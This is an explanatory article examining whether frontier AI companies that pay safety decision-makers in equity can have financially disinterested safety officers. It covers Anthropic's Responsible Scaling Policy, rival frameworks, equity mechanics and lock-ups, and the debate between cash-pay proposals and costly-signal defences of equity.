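# Can an AI company that pays its staff in equity have a financially disinterested safety officer?

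## Who makes safety decisions at frontier AI companies and how they are paid

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these four has published a policy for testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release. Employees make most of those decisions. The companies pay almost all their staff partly in equity, which includes shares, stock options and similar claims whose value follows the company's. An employee who holds back a profitable model may therefore lose money.

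Critics of paying safety decision-makers in equity want companies to pay them only in cash, or to have outsiders with no stake in the company decide instead. Defenders answer that equity does little harm to judgment and that a company would struggle to recruit good safety staff without it.

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, safety decisions can affect the wealth of the people who make them. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve its risk assessments and the release plans based on them. Anthropic gave the RSO post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, in October 2024. Amodei and Kaplan are both co-founders. In November 2026 the company completed the largest initial public offering (IPO, a first sale of shares to the public) in history. Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock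 in the offering, according to Novaknown's article *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus. If the company's experts had told Amodei and Kaplan two weeks earlier that a new model's safeguards fell short, refusing to approve its release could have lowered the price of the shares both were about to sell.

Anthropic activated part of its safety policy just before its initial public offering, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This second-hand evidence is weak, but if the report is right, people with a great deal of money at stake invoked their own company's safety rules at an awkward moment. It is unclear whether doing so went against their financial interest, because a company that announces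 a dangerous ability in its newest model also advertises how capable the model is, and some investors may like that.

### What counts as disinterested

The decision in this example is a threshold call, which is a decision about whether a model has reached a defined level of danger or whether its safeguards are good enough to proceed. A safety officer is anyone whose approval settles a threshold call, or whose assessment settles it in practice, whatever their job title. A chief executive who signs a risk report is a safety officer in this sense. So is a biologist far below executive rank, if the signatories always accept the biologist's reading of the test results.

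People are financially disinterested in a decision if neither they nor their household stands to gain or lose anything material from the outcome. Independence is a wider test that requires having no ties of employment, loyalty or friendship to those who care about the outcome. An adviser on a fixed fee who is married to an Anthropic engineer with unsold shares is not disinterested. A retired professor who owns no shares but has been a close friend of the chief executive for thirty years is disinterested but not independent. Salaried staff are never fully independent of their employer, whatever they own. They also have what economists call career concerns, meaning that how they will look to present and future employers affects their decisions today.

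The distinction between disinterest and independence comes from US corporate law, where courts must often decide whether a company director can be trusted to judge a deal. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Supreme Court of Delaware, the state where Anthropic and most other large American companies are incorporated, treated directors as interested if they stood on both sides of a transaction or expected a personal financial benefit from it that stockholders in general would not share. Directors were independent if they decided on the merits and not under outside influence, and the court later accepted that a long friendship could be such an influence. Delaware's legislature combined the two ideas in a 2025 amendment, under which a disinterested director must have no material interest in the transaction and no material relationship with anyone who has one.

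One part of Delaware's legal test for disinterestedness is poorly suited to AI safety decisions. A director who owns a million shares is not "interested" in a decision merely because it will raise the share price, since every other stockholder gains in proportion. That makes sense for most business decisions, because the director's job is to serve the company and its stockholders, and owning shares gives the director a reason to do so. But the purpose of deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold is to protect people outside the company, who own no shares and would bear the harm if a dangerous model got out. For these decisions, the gain that all stockholders share is itself the conflict of interest. A safety officer could satisfy this part of the test and still have tens of millions of dollars at stake in the decision.

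Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as intended to be "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The trustees elect a majority of the board through a special class of stock that has no economic rights. Anthropic has therefore accepted in a legal filing that financial disinterest is worth having at the top of its structure, but employees lower down make the day-to-day decisions about safety thresholds.

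### The decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic defines thresholds for four dangers. The lowest covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. The other two cover models trusted so widely that they could carry out serious sabotage, and models that automate research, especially AI research.

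These definitions leave a lot to judgment. AI research counts as automated if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and finds it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Two honest experts could read the same data differently, and if a financial stake leads an expert to prefer one answer, that preference could influence their reading.

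Safety decisions at Anthropic now leave more room for judgment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and commits unconditionally only to the plans, arguing that pausing alone could leave the field to less careful developers. Each risk report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. A safety officer who once checked whether a required safeguard was in place must now also weigh the models' benefits to the world against the chance of catastrophe, and those benefits overlap considerably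 with the company's commercial success.

Anthropic's subject experts first assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only after approving it, and include their decision and the internal feedback.

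Anthropic requires the board and the LTBT to explicitly approve the risk report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed. This is the company's term for reasoning that it may go ahead even though AI systems such as its own impose a high absolute risk on the world, partly because other developers' systems create much of that risk anyway. Whether the requirement applies is a matter of opinion, because someone inside the company has to judge whether the absolute risk is high and whether the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision. If the drafters and signatories conclude that the risk is low, the company doesn't need approval from any disinterested person.

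Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with every model, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The RSO signs the risk reports, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, receives reports of non-compliance and decides how to interpret the policy. The same employee also proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT.

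Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. While a founder holds it, both required signatures come from people whose wealth is largely Anthropic stock, and that shared kind of stake makes the two signatures a weaker check. An argument for choosing a founder is that a founder has the standing to refuse a release, and one who has just sold $280 million of shares needs the next million less than a junior researcher does.

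Other employees can object. Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 of them, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. It accepts anonymous complaints, and any complaint about the RSO must go to at least one board member. These measures make a bad decision harder to hide because more people know the reasoning, but they don't extend that knowledge to people without equity. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but the policy has no such rule for the RSO, the chief executive or the experts who draft the reports.

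### The decision at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI separates the assessment from the decision to a greater degree. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI sorts models' abilities into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

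OpenAI's staff first run automated evaluations that serve as proxies for these abilities. If the results suggest that a model may have reached a higher tier, they look at further evidence, such as tests by human experts, and then make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The company reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule the possibility out. Such a default helps against motivated reasoning because a person who wants the model to pass has to produce evidence that it is below the threshold. It does not eliminate motivated reasoning, since somebody must still decide when the possibility has been ruled out.

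The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee, then advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still cites for the details of its deployment governance, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Whether SAG members are safety officers in the sense used here depends on how often the leadership follows their advice. If it nearly always does, they in effect make the decision, and theirs is the equity that matters.

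OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is unusual in having received no equity when the company reorganised in October 2025. At that time, the person with final authority over releases therefore had no direct share in the company, while the staff who advised him did. He still had other financial ties, for instance as a large shareholder in Reddit, which licenses its data to OpenAI. His case shows that an AI company can formally give a threshold decision to someone who holds none of its stock, but few people would regard the head of the company as a neutral judge of its products.

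In July 2026 OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had developed and run many of the tests behind the SAG's recommendations. OpenAI's governance framework was written before the break-up and still lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes. The break-up matters for expertise and lines of authority, and it removed the closest thing OpenAI had to a control function for catastrophic risk. A control function is a unit, such as a bank's risk, compliance or audit department, that checks the business rather than earning money for it. The break-up matters less for financial disinterest, because as long as other OpenAI employees do the testing, the testers still have a financial stake in the company.

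Under the Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, revised in September 2025, staff write a safety case when they find that a model has reached what the company calls a critical capability level. A safety case argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. In the February 2025 version, the company named the councils that could make this judgment, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Meta assigned release decisions to senior management in its Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025. Its leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

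None of the four companies gives ordinary threshold decisions to an outsider, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both give a founder a central role. The companies differ much more in what kind of equity the decision-makers hold and how easily they can get rid of it.

### How equity pay works

Most equity pay consists of restricted stock units (RSUs) and options. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share on a set date if the holder still works for the company. Its value is the share price. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, usually the share price on the day of the grant. The holder gains the difference if the share price rises above the exercise price, and nothing otherwise.

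When news moves the share price, options gain or lose a larger percentage of their value than RSUs do. At a share price of $83, exercising an option with an exercise price of $43 would yield $40. If the share price falls by a quarter, to $62.25, an RSU loses a quarter of its value, but exercising the option would yield only $19.25, which is 52% less.

Staff come to own this equity gradually, through vesting. At American technology companies, this commonly takes four years, with a first portion vesting after twelve months and the rest in monthly or quarterly steps. Private companies often also require that the company list its shares or be sold before any RSUs vest. Where this second condition applies, a decision that delays the listing delays the entire payment.

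Most companies also make new grants every year to the people they want to keep, so a safety officer who sells every share on the day it vests reduces their stake but still has several years of unvested equity. The size of next year's grant depends on what the company thinks of the officer's work.

Anthropic's final IPO prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under RSUs, according to *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). At the offer price of $83, those shares come to $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives the same headcount and a total of $232 billion.

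The average overstates what a typical employee's equity is worth, because it does not subtract the price that option holders must pay for their shares and because early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. It is a better measure of what someone with the average holding stands to gain or lose from a decision that moves the share price. When the price moves by a dollar, an option whose exercise price is well below the market price gains or loses about a dollar, just as an RSU does. The average of $43.9 million corresponds to about 528,000 shares, so each 1% change in the $83 share price changes the value of that holding by roughly $440,000.

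That figure helps show what "material" means in the definition of disinterest. If postponing an important model lowered the share price by 1 per cent, the loss on an average holding would exceed most people's annual salary. The loss would be on paper, and nobody can know in advance how investors will react to a postponement, or whether a harmful release would lower the price more. A safety officer who plans to hold the shares for a long time might even want more caution to protect their value. The size of the stake therefore gives the officer a financial interest in the decision, but does not establish which decision the officer will prefer.

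Safety jobs come with equity, as other jobs do. When OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025, it offered equity on top of the salary. Anthropic's standard job-posting text in 2025 promised equity to full-time employees, with no exception for safety research. Anthropic also keeps hiring for work that informs its decisions about safety thresholds. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for analysts to keep its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

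### Profit participation units

OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but had to limit their profits. Ordinary shares did not fit that structure, so for years OpenAI gave employees its own instrument, the profit participation unit (PPU), which was a claim on a share of the subsidiary's future profits. PPUs vested over time like RSUs and carried no vote. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so in practice the units were worth what investors would pay for them.

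In principle, a cap on profits weakens the conflict of interest, because once a unit reaches its cap, its holder gains nothing from a further rise in the company's value. But the caps were high multiples of the original value, so staff still had a strong interest in growth for years.

OpenAI dropped this design in its October 2025 recapitalisation. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, with ordinary stock and no cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. PPUs became stock. An OpenAI safety officer now holds much the same kind of equity as a counterpart at Anthropic, with no limit on how much it can gain in value.

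### When staff can sell

Alphabet and Meta give staff RSUs in publicly traded shares. Employees can sell the shares soon after they vest and put the money elsewhere. Both companies also earn most of their money from advertising, so delaying one AI model affects a smaller part of their share value. A safety officer at Google DeepMind has a real financial stake in a threshold decision, but Alphabet's other businesses dilute it. Dina (2026) noted in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, on the day of the listing, that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, so the officer's stake also includes a small interest in a competitor.

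Shares in a private company don't trade on a public market. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell shares to investors or back to the company. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person can sell. Until then, an employee may be rich on paper but have most of that wealth in a single asset whose price depends on the company's next model.

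The sums have become very large:

| Date | Sale | Valuation of the company | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff sell $6.6 billion of stock | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic tender offer for staff | About $350 billion, as reported | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI staff sell about $7 billion of stock | $852 billion | OpenAI itself |
| November 2026 | Anthropic IPO; founders among the sellers | About $1.5 trillion | Institutions and the public |

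A tender offer can both reduce and increase a safety officer's financial conflict of interest. It lets the officer turn part of their stake into cash, whose value later decisions cannot affect. But it also makes the company's valuation especially important to staff on a particular date, so a safety threshold decision in the weeks before could be unusually costly to them if it lowered the valuation. When the company is the buyer, as OpenAI was in August 2026, staff depend on its management for both the chance to sell and the price.

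Staff who sell early also lose out when valuations rise quickly. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), investors in a private round valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Six months later, the offer price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff have yet to receive. An officer who had sold all their shares that spring to judge the next model without a financial stake would have missed a large gain.

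A listing lets staff sell their shares, but only gradually. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026, and its shares opened at $111.50 before falling to around $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day. Most of the rest remained subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after an offering. The next day, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counted billions of insiders' shares still under such restrictions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a schedule of later dates on which more stock may become eligible for resale. The shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown. The average staff holding had lost more than $15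 million on paper in the four trading days since the first trade, and most of it was still locked up.

Even after a lock-up ends, a safety officer cannot sell shares at will. US law forbids employees of a listed company to trade on important information that the public does not have. An unpublished finding that a new model is too dangerous to release would often count as such information, so the officer who learns of it first could not sell. To have no financial interest when deciding whether the model is safe to release, the officer would need to have sold well beforehand, or under a trading plan fixed in advance, and to hold no unvested grants.

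OpenAI has not yet listed. It had filed a draft for its own listing by June 2026, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that the market now expected the listing in 2027. Until then, OpenAI's safety staff can reduce their stake only when the company arranges a sale, and the threshold decisions they make in the meantime will help determine the share price.

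## The case for paying safety decision-makers only in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed cash pay in a September 2024 post titled "Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity". He argued that people in the field had spent years debating elaborate schemes for controlling advanced AI while AI companies were failing at something much simpler. The companies give nearly all their staff a large part of their pay in equity, including the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people whose job is to raise the alarm stand to lose large sums by doing so. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict of interest.

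The proposal covers far fewer people than the whole staff. Scholl named company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) as the most obvious people to include. A company would still have to list everyone covered, and at Anthropic that list would need to include the chief executive, the RSO and the experts who draft the risk reports. Raymond Arnold, commenting on the post as Raemon, would have preferred to take equity away from all technical and policy staff, so that many more people could look at the risks without this distortion, but thought it might cost too much.

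In a later discussion, Scholl answered a version of the objection that anyone who would put money ahead of human survival should not have the job at all. Scholl argued that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake, or that a particular action would help. Honourable people can rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

Suppose novices with access to a new model do somewhat better at planning a biological attack than novices without it, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The evaluator can call the result noise or ask for another six weeks of tests. Both choices are defensible, and an evaluator with a financial reason to prefer the first may never notice that this reason influenced the decision.

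### How much an evaluator could lose

Scholl's second premise, that equity would fall in value if releases stopped, is the one that most needs testing. A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

loss = (vested equity + expected unvested equity + expected future grants) × percentage fall in value

Expected unvested equity is the value of an employee's existing unvested grants, reduced for the chance that the employee leaves before they vest. Future grants count only to the extent that their value would fall with the company's.

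The figures below are illustrative. The evaluator has $2 million of vested equity, $600,000 of expected unvested equity and $400,000 of expected future grants. The founder has $10 billion in all.

| | Evaluator with $3 million at stake | Founder with $10 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fall after a delay | $150,000 | $500 million |
| 80% fall after a full halt | $2.4 million | $8 billion |

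A 5% fall takes the same share of the evaluator's stake as of the founder's, but the evaluator may feel it more. The $150,000 the evaluator loses could have been the deposit on a house, while a founder with $9.5 billion left can live as before. A founder who plans to give the money away or start another company would still miss the $500 million.

These losses assume that the company acts on the warning. An evaluator who thinks a warning has a one-in-five chance of causing the delay has an expected loss of $30,000 rather than $150,000. For a chief executive who makes the final decision, the chance is close to one, and the chief executive also has the largest stake.

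A fall of 80% after a full halt is a guess, but a reasonable one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion of cash on hand, less than a tenth of the value that the offering later put on the company. Anthropic also had commitments of roughly $800 billion to pay for computing power. If it stopped releasing models for good, the existing ones would bring in money for a while, but rivals would overtake them and Anthropic would still owe those payments. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. In the case of a halt, Scholl's premise is therefore close to what Anthropic tells investors.

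A short delay erodes a company's lead much less than a long one. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of models' abilities, at six to twelve months. Taken literally, this means a company that stands still while its rivals advance loses between 16% and 29% of its lead after three months, and between 75% and 94% after two years. PitchBook also notes that the cost of switching suppliers does not fade in the same way, because business customers have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, deep into their own systems. Few of them would replace it because a model arrived a few weeks late.

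### When a delay would not lower the value

A delay that investors already expect should have little effect on the share price. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives them a reason to expect some delays, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they do, the share price already reflects part of the cost of future caution.

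A company can also keep a model from the general public and still sell it to selected customers. Anthropic ran a limited-access programme for its Mythos-class models and widened it in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Investors still valued the company at close to a trillion dollars in its May funding round, which raised $65 billion according to Anthropic (2026). This is weak evidence that restricting a model doesn't lower the share price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid if Anthropic had released those models to everyone.

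An officer with equity has less to fear from an industry-wide pause than from a pause by one company. If every leading company pauses at once, none loses ground to another, though investors may still value all of them lower. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow frontier model development only if its rivals did too.

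A delay can even raise a company's value if it prevents an accident. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expected safety failures to hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

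Suppose a delay costs stockholders 5% of the company's value and the accident would destroy half of it. Stockholders gain on average if the delay cuts the probability of the accident by more than 10 percentage points, since 10% of one half is 5%. An officer who holds equity and believes the delay would cut the probability by more than that has a financial reason to recommend it.

This incentive to be careful has a limit, because stockholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Even if the accident would wipe out the company, a delay that costs 5% of the company's value benefits stockholders only if it cuts the probability of the accident by more than 5 percentage points. If the delay removed a 3% chance of the accident, stockholders would lose money on it, even if the accident would also kill millions of people. Equity therefore gives an officer a fair reason to prevent likely accidents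 that would hurt the company, but too weak a reason to prevent the unlikely ones that would mostly hurt everybody else, which are largely what companies wrote their threshold policies for.

### What a cash-only rule must cover

Changing the form of next year's pay would do little by itself. At the offer price, the average Anthropic employee had equity worth tens of millions of dollars, and an officer who switched to a cash salary tomorrow would still own it. For the officer to be financially disinterested, the rule would have to reach at least these holdings:

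- Vested shares and options in the company. The officer has to sell them, or stay out of threshold calls until the sale is complete.
- Unvested grants. The company has to exchange them for a sum in dollars that it fixes when the officer takes the post. A promise to pay whatever the shares are worth on the vesting date would be cash in name only.
- The household's holdings. A spouse's unvested grants at the same company are especially awkward, because the spouse would have to give up equity for a job that somebody else holds.
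- Stock in other AI companies. Researchers move between laboratories and may keep what they earned at the last one. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned in OpenAI's tender offer. A stake in a rival could make delay at the officer's own company more attractive, while a stake in a chip supplier would probably favour release.
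- Bonuses that depend on launches, revenue or the share price.
- Equity in a later post. An officer who expects to move back to ordinary research next year still has future grants at stake. The company could require a waiting period before it grants that person equity again.

Scholl thought that people with influence over risk assessments should ideally sell their stock in other AI companies too, but conceded that this is difficult when those companies make up so much of the market. Scholl argued that stock in their own company matters far more because employees have much more influence over its value. A workable rule might ban individual AI stocks but permit broad index funds, which would leave a small financial interest in AI companies.

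The cash must also be the same whichever way the decision goes. A reader of Scholl's post suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. A second reader pointed out that this would exclude anyone without another income. It would also give evaluators a financial reason to find danger.

A safety officer could give up equity and still have a say in the company. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes Class E stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so a safety officer could hold it and remain financially disinterested.

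The rule is hardest to apply to founders. Paying Amodei or Kaplan a cash salary would do almost nothing to reduce their financial interest, since their wealth comes from stock they already own, and few founders would sell all of it to keep signing risk reports. A company that took the proposal seriously would probably have to give the final decision to someone else. Moving only junior evaluators to cash pay would remove their $150,000 conflict but leave the founders' $500 million conflict in place.

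Defenders of equity pay point out that a warning is more convincing to colleagues when it costs the speaker money. Scholl's proposal gives up that advantage in return for judgment that money has not biased. It also requires the company to find cash for pay that it now covers with stock, although only for a minority of its staff.

### Sales, pledges, trusts and windfall equity

Some officers could reduce their stake without a new pay system. The simplest way is to sell equity, but the company and the lock-up limit how much they can sell. Under the 10% limit that Dina reported for Anthropic's first day of trading, the evaluator in the example could sell $200,000 of the $2 million in vested equity. A 5% fall in the equity's value would then cost the evaluator $140,000 instead of $150,000. Even after selling all $2 million, the evaluator would still have $1 million of unvested and future equity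 at stake and could lose $50,000 from the same fall.

Staff who sell shares may also put the proceeds back into the company's stock, where the money is at risk again. An Anthropic employee who helped colleagues plan their taxes and donations believed that many had used money from earlier sales to exercise more options, because the tax rules made this a good way to increase what they could later donate.

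An officer who makes a binding pledge of equity to charity will not personally receive the money from it. One Anthropic employee has legally committed half of their equity to charity. The company encouraged such pledges by matching them three to one on up to half the equity of relatively early employees, and one to one on up to a quarter for later ones.

When the company matches donated shares, a pledge makes the evaluator less self-interested but may make the share price matter more. Suppose the evaluator pledges half of the $3 million stake, and the company adds three dollars for each dollar that the pledged shares bring in. A 5% fall in the share price then costs the evaluator only $75,000 personally, but the charities lose $300,000 of the $6 million they were due to receive. An evaluator who cares about those charities as much as about personal wealth would weigh this as a $375,000 loss,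 compared with $150,000 without the pledge. The pledge would satisfy the definition of financial disinterest only if it covered the whole stake and the evaluator gained nothing material from the gift, such as a job at the charity.

At a private company, employees also need permission to give their shares away. According to messages CNBC saw in June 2024, OpenAI's donation rounds would likely be open only to active employees and were not guaranteed to happen.

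A blind trust hands the assets to a trustee, who manages them without telling the owner what the trust holds. It works because the trustee sells the original stock and buys other assets. If a lock-up or the rules of a private company prevent the sale, the officer knows what is in the trust and has the same stake as before. Employees also usually cannot transfer unvested grants to a trust. A trust is therefore most useful at a listed company such as Alphabet, where the trustee can sell at once, but there the officer could sell the shares and buy an index fund without a trust.

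Raemon suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that was safely bringing massive benefits. An officer whose payout depended on the company's success would still want it to beat its rivals, while one whose payout depended on the world's success would lose nothing if a safer company succeeded first. Either version would give the officer a reason to accept a delay that made a good outcome more likely.

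Windfall equity pays out only if AI safely improves the world enough, which someone would have to judge, perhaps decades later. It pays nothing after a catastrophe, and also nothing if development stops for good and nothing much happens. Suppose an officer believes that a release has a 60% chance of leading to the windfall and a 40% chance of catastrophe, while a permanent halt would certainly lead to neither. Only a release could earn the officer a payout, so the equity still gives them a financial reason to favor it. Of these remedies, only selling all the equity is certain to remove the officer's financial stake.

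### Equity as a hold over people who leave

Equity can also discourage people from speaking after they have left. A company cannot easily take back salary it has paid, but a private company's rules may determine who can keep vested shares and who can sell them. A former safety officer who wants to warn the public about a model may have to risk most of their savings to do so.

OpenAI's former staff faced this choice until 2024. On 17 May that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked leavers to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (passage reproduced in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring over worries about safety, refused to sign and expected to lose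 equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman apologised the next day. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Its exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, which Altman claimed not to have known about and found embarrassing. Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe that Altman had not known. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) reported that the documents bore Altman's signature and gave the company wide power over departing employees' equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to sign.

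On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The ban stayed in force where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI never carried out its threat to cancel units, but this is only a partial defence, because such a threat works for as long as people believe it.

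OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees through its control over tender offers. CNBC found that in at least two offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of stock, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees also usually had to wait months longer to sell. Fortune reported that earlier offers had penalised former employees who joined competitors, where a safety researcher who resigns in protest is quite likely to find work.

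OpenAI changed this policy in June 2024 and promised current and former employees equal treatment in its annual tender offers, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. The sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December took place under the looser rules. But US senators had asked OpenAI that summer whether it would also remove any other provision it could use to penalise staff who raised concerns publicly, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, but did not answer the question about tender offers.

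A stock market listing weakens this kind of hold, because former employees can sell their shares without asking the company once their lock-up ends. Cash pay also weakens it, but only once the company has paid. An employer can attach the same promise of silence to cash severance, or to a deferred bonus that the employee would lose by speaking.

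## The case for letting safety staff hold equity

Defenders of equity pay generally accept that it creates a conflict of interest, but argue that the conflict does little damage or that equity has benefits that a cash salary lacks. Some of their best arguments come from a critic of equity pay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had already suggested something like Scholl's proposal to various people when he commented on Scholl's 2024 post with the strongest objection he knew of.

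### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Greenblatt's objection relies on the idea of a costly signal, an action that persuades others because nobody would do it without a serious reason. An evaluator with equity who asks the company to hold back a model is asking to lose money, so colleagues can infer that the evaluator takes the danger seriously. Colleagues would learn less from the same request by an evaluator on a cash salary, who would lose no money by making it.

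Suppose a company tests 100 models, and 20 of them have a serious problem. An evaluator paid in cash reports nearly all of these problems but also raises many false alarms. An evaluator paid in equity reports a problem only when fairly sure, so the company gets fewer false alarms but misses more serious problems.

| | Cash-paid evaluator | Equity-paid evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 models with a serious problem | 18 | 12 |
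| Warnings about the 80 harmless models | 24 | 4 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 43% | 75% |

If managers act only on warnings that are more likely right than wrong, they ignore every warning from the cash-paid evaluator, and the company holds back no dangerous models. With an equity-paid evaluator, it holds back 12. If managers act on every warning, the company with the cash-paid evaluator holds back 18 dangerous models but also causes 24 needless delays. Greenblatt saw that the argument depends on how managers respond to warnings. He asked how much of the problem comes from evaluators who fail to raise the alarm, and how much from a company that ignores them when they raise it.

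The example also assumes that equity discourages false alarms more than justified warnings. If it halved both, the evaluator would give 9 justified warnings and 12 false ones, so 43% would still be justified. The company would hear fewer warnings and have no more reason to believe them. This could easily happen with the ambiguous test results that worry Scholl, because an evaluator who can't tell a serious problem from a harmless one can't hold back only the false alarms.

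Another reader of Scholl's post, who writes as aysja, thought the argument was backwards. Ideally, an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then takes the action it had already chosen for that level of risk. If the company's response depends on what the warning cost the evaluator, aysja argued, its way of managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he did not expect AI companies to have a system that worked so well, and he thought even a well-run company would find it tricky to choose its actions in advance. Anthropic's later retreat from its promise to pause under defined conditions supports him on this.

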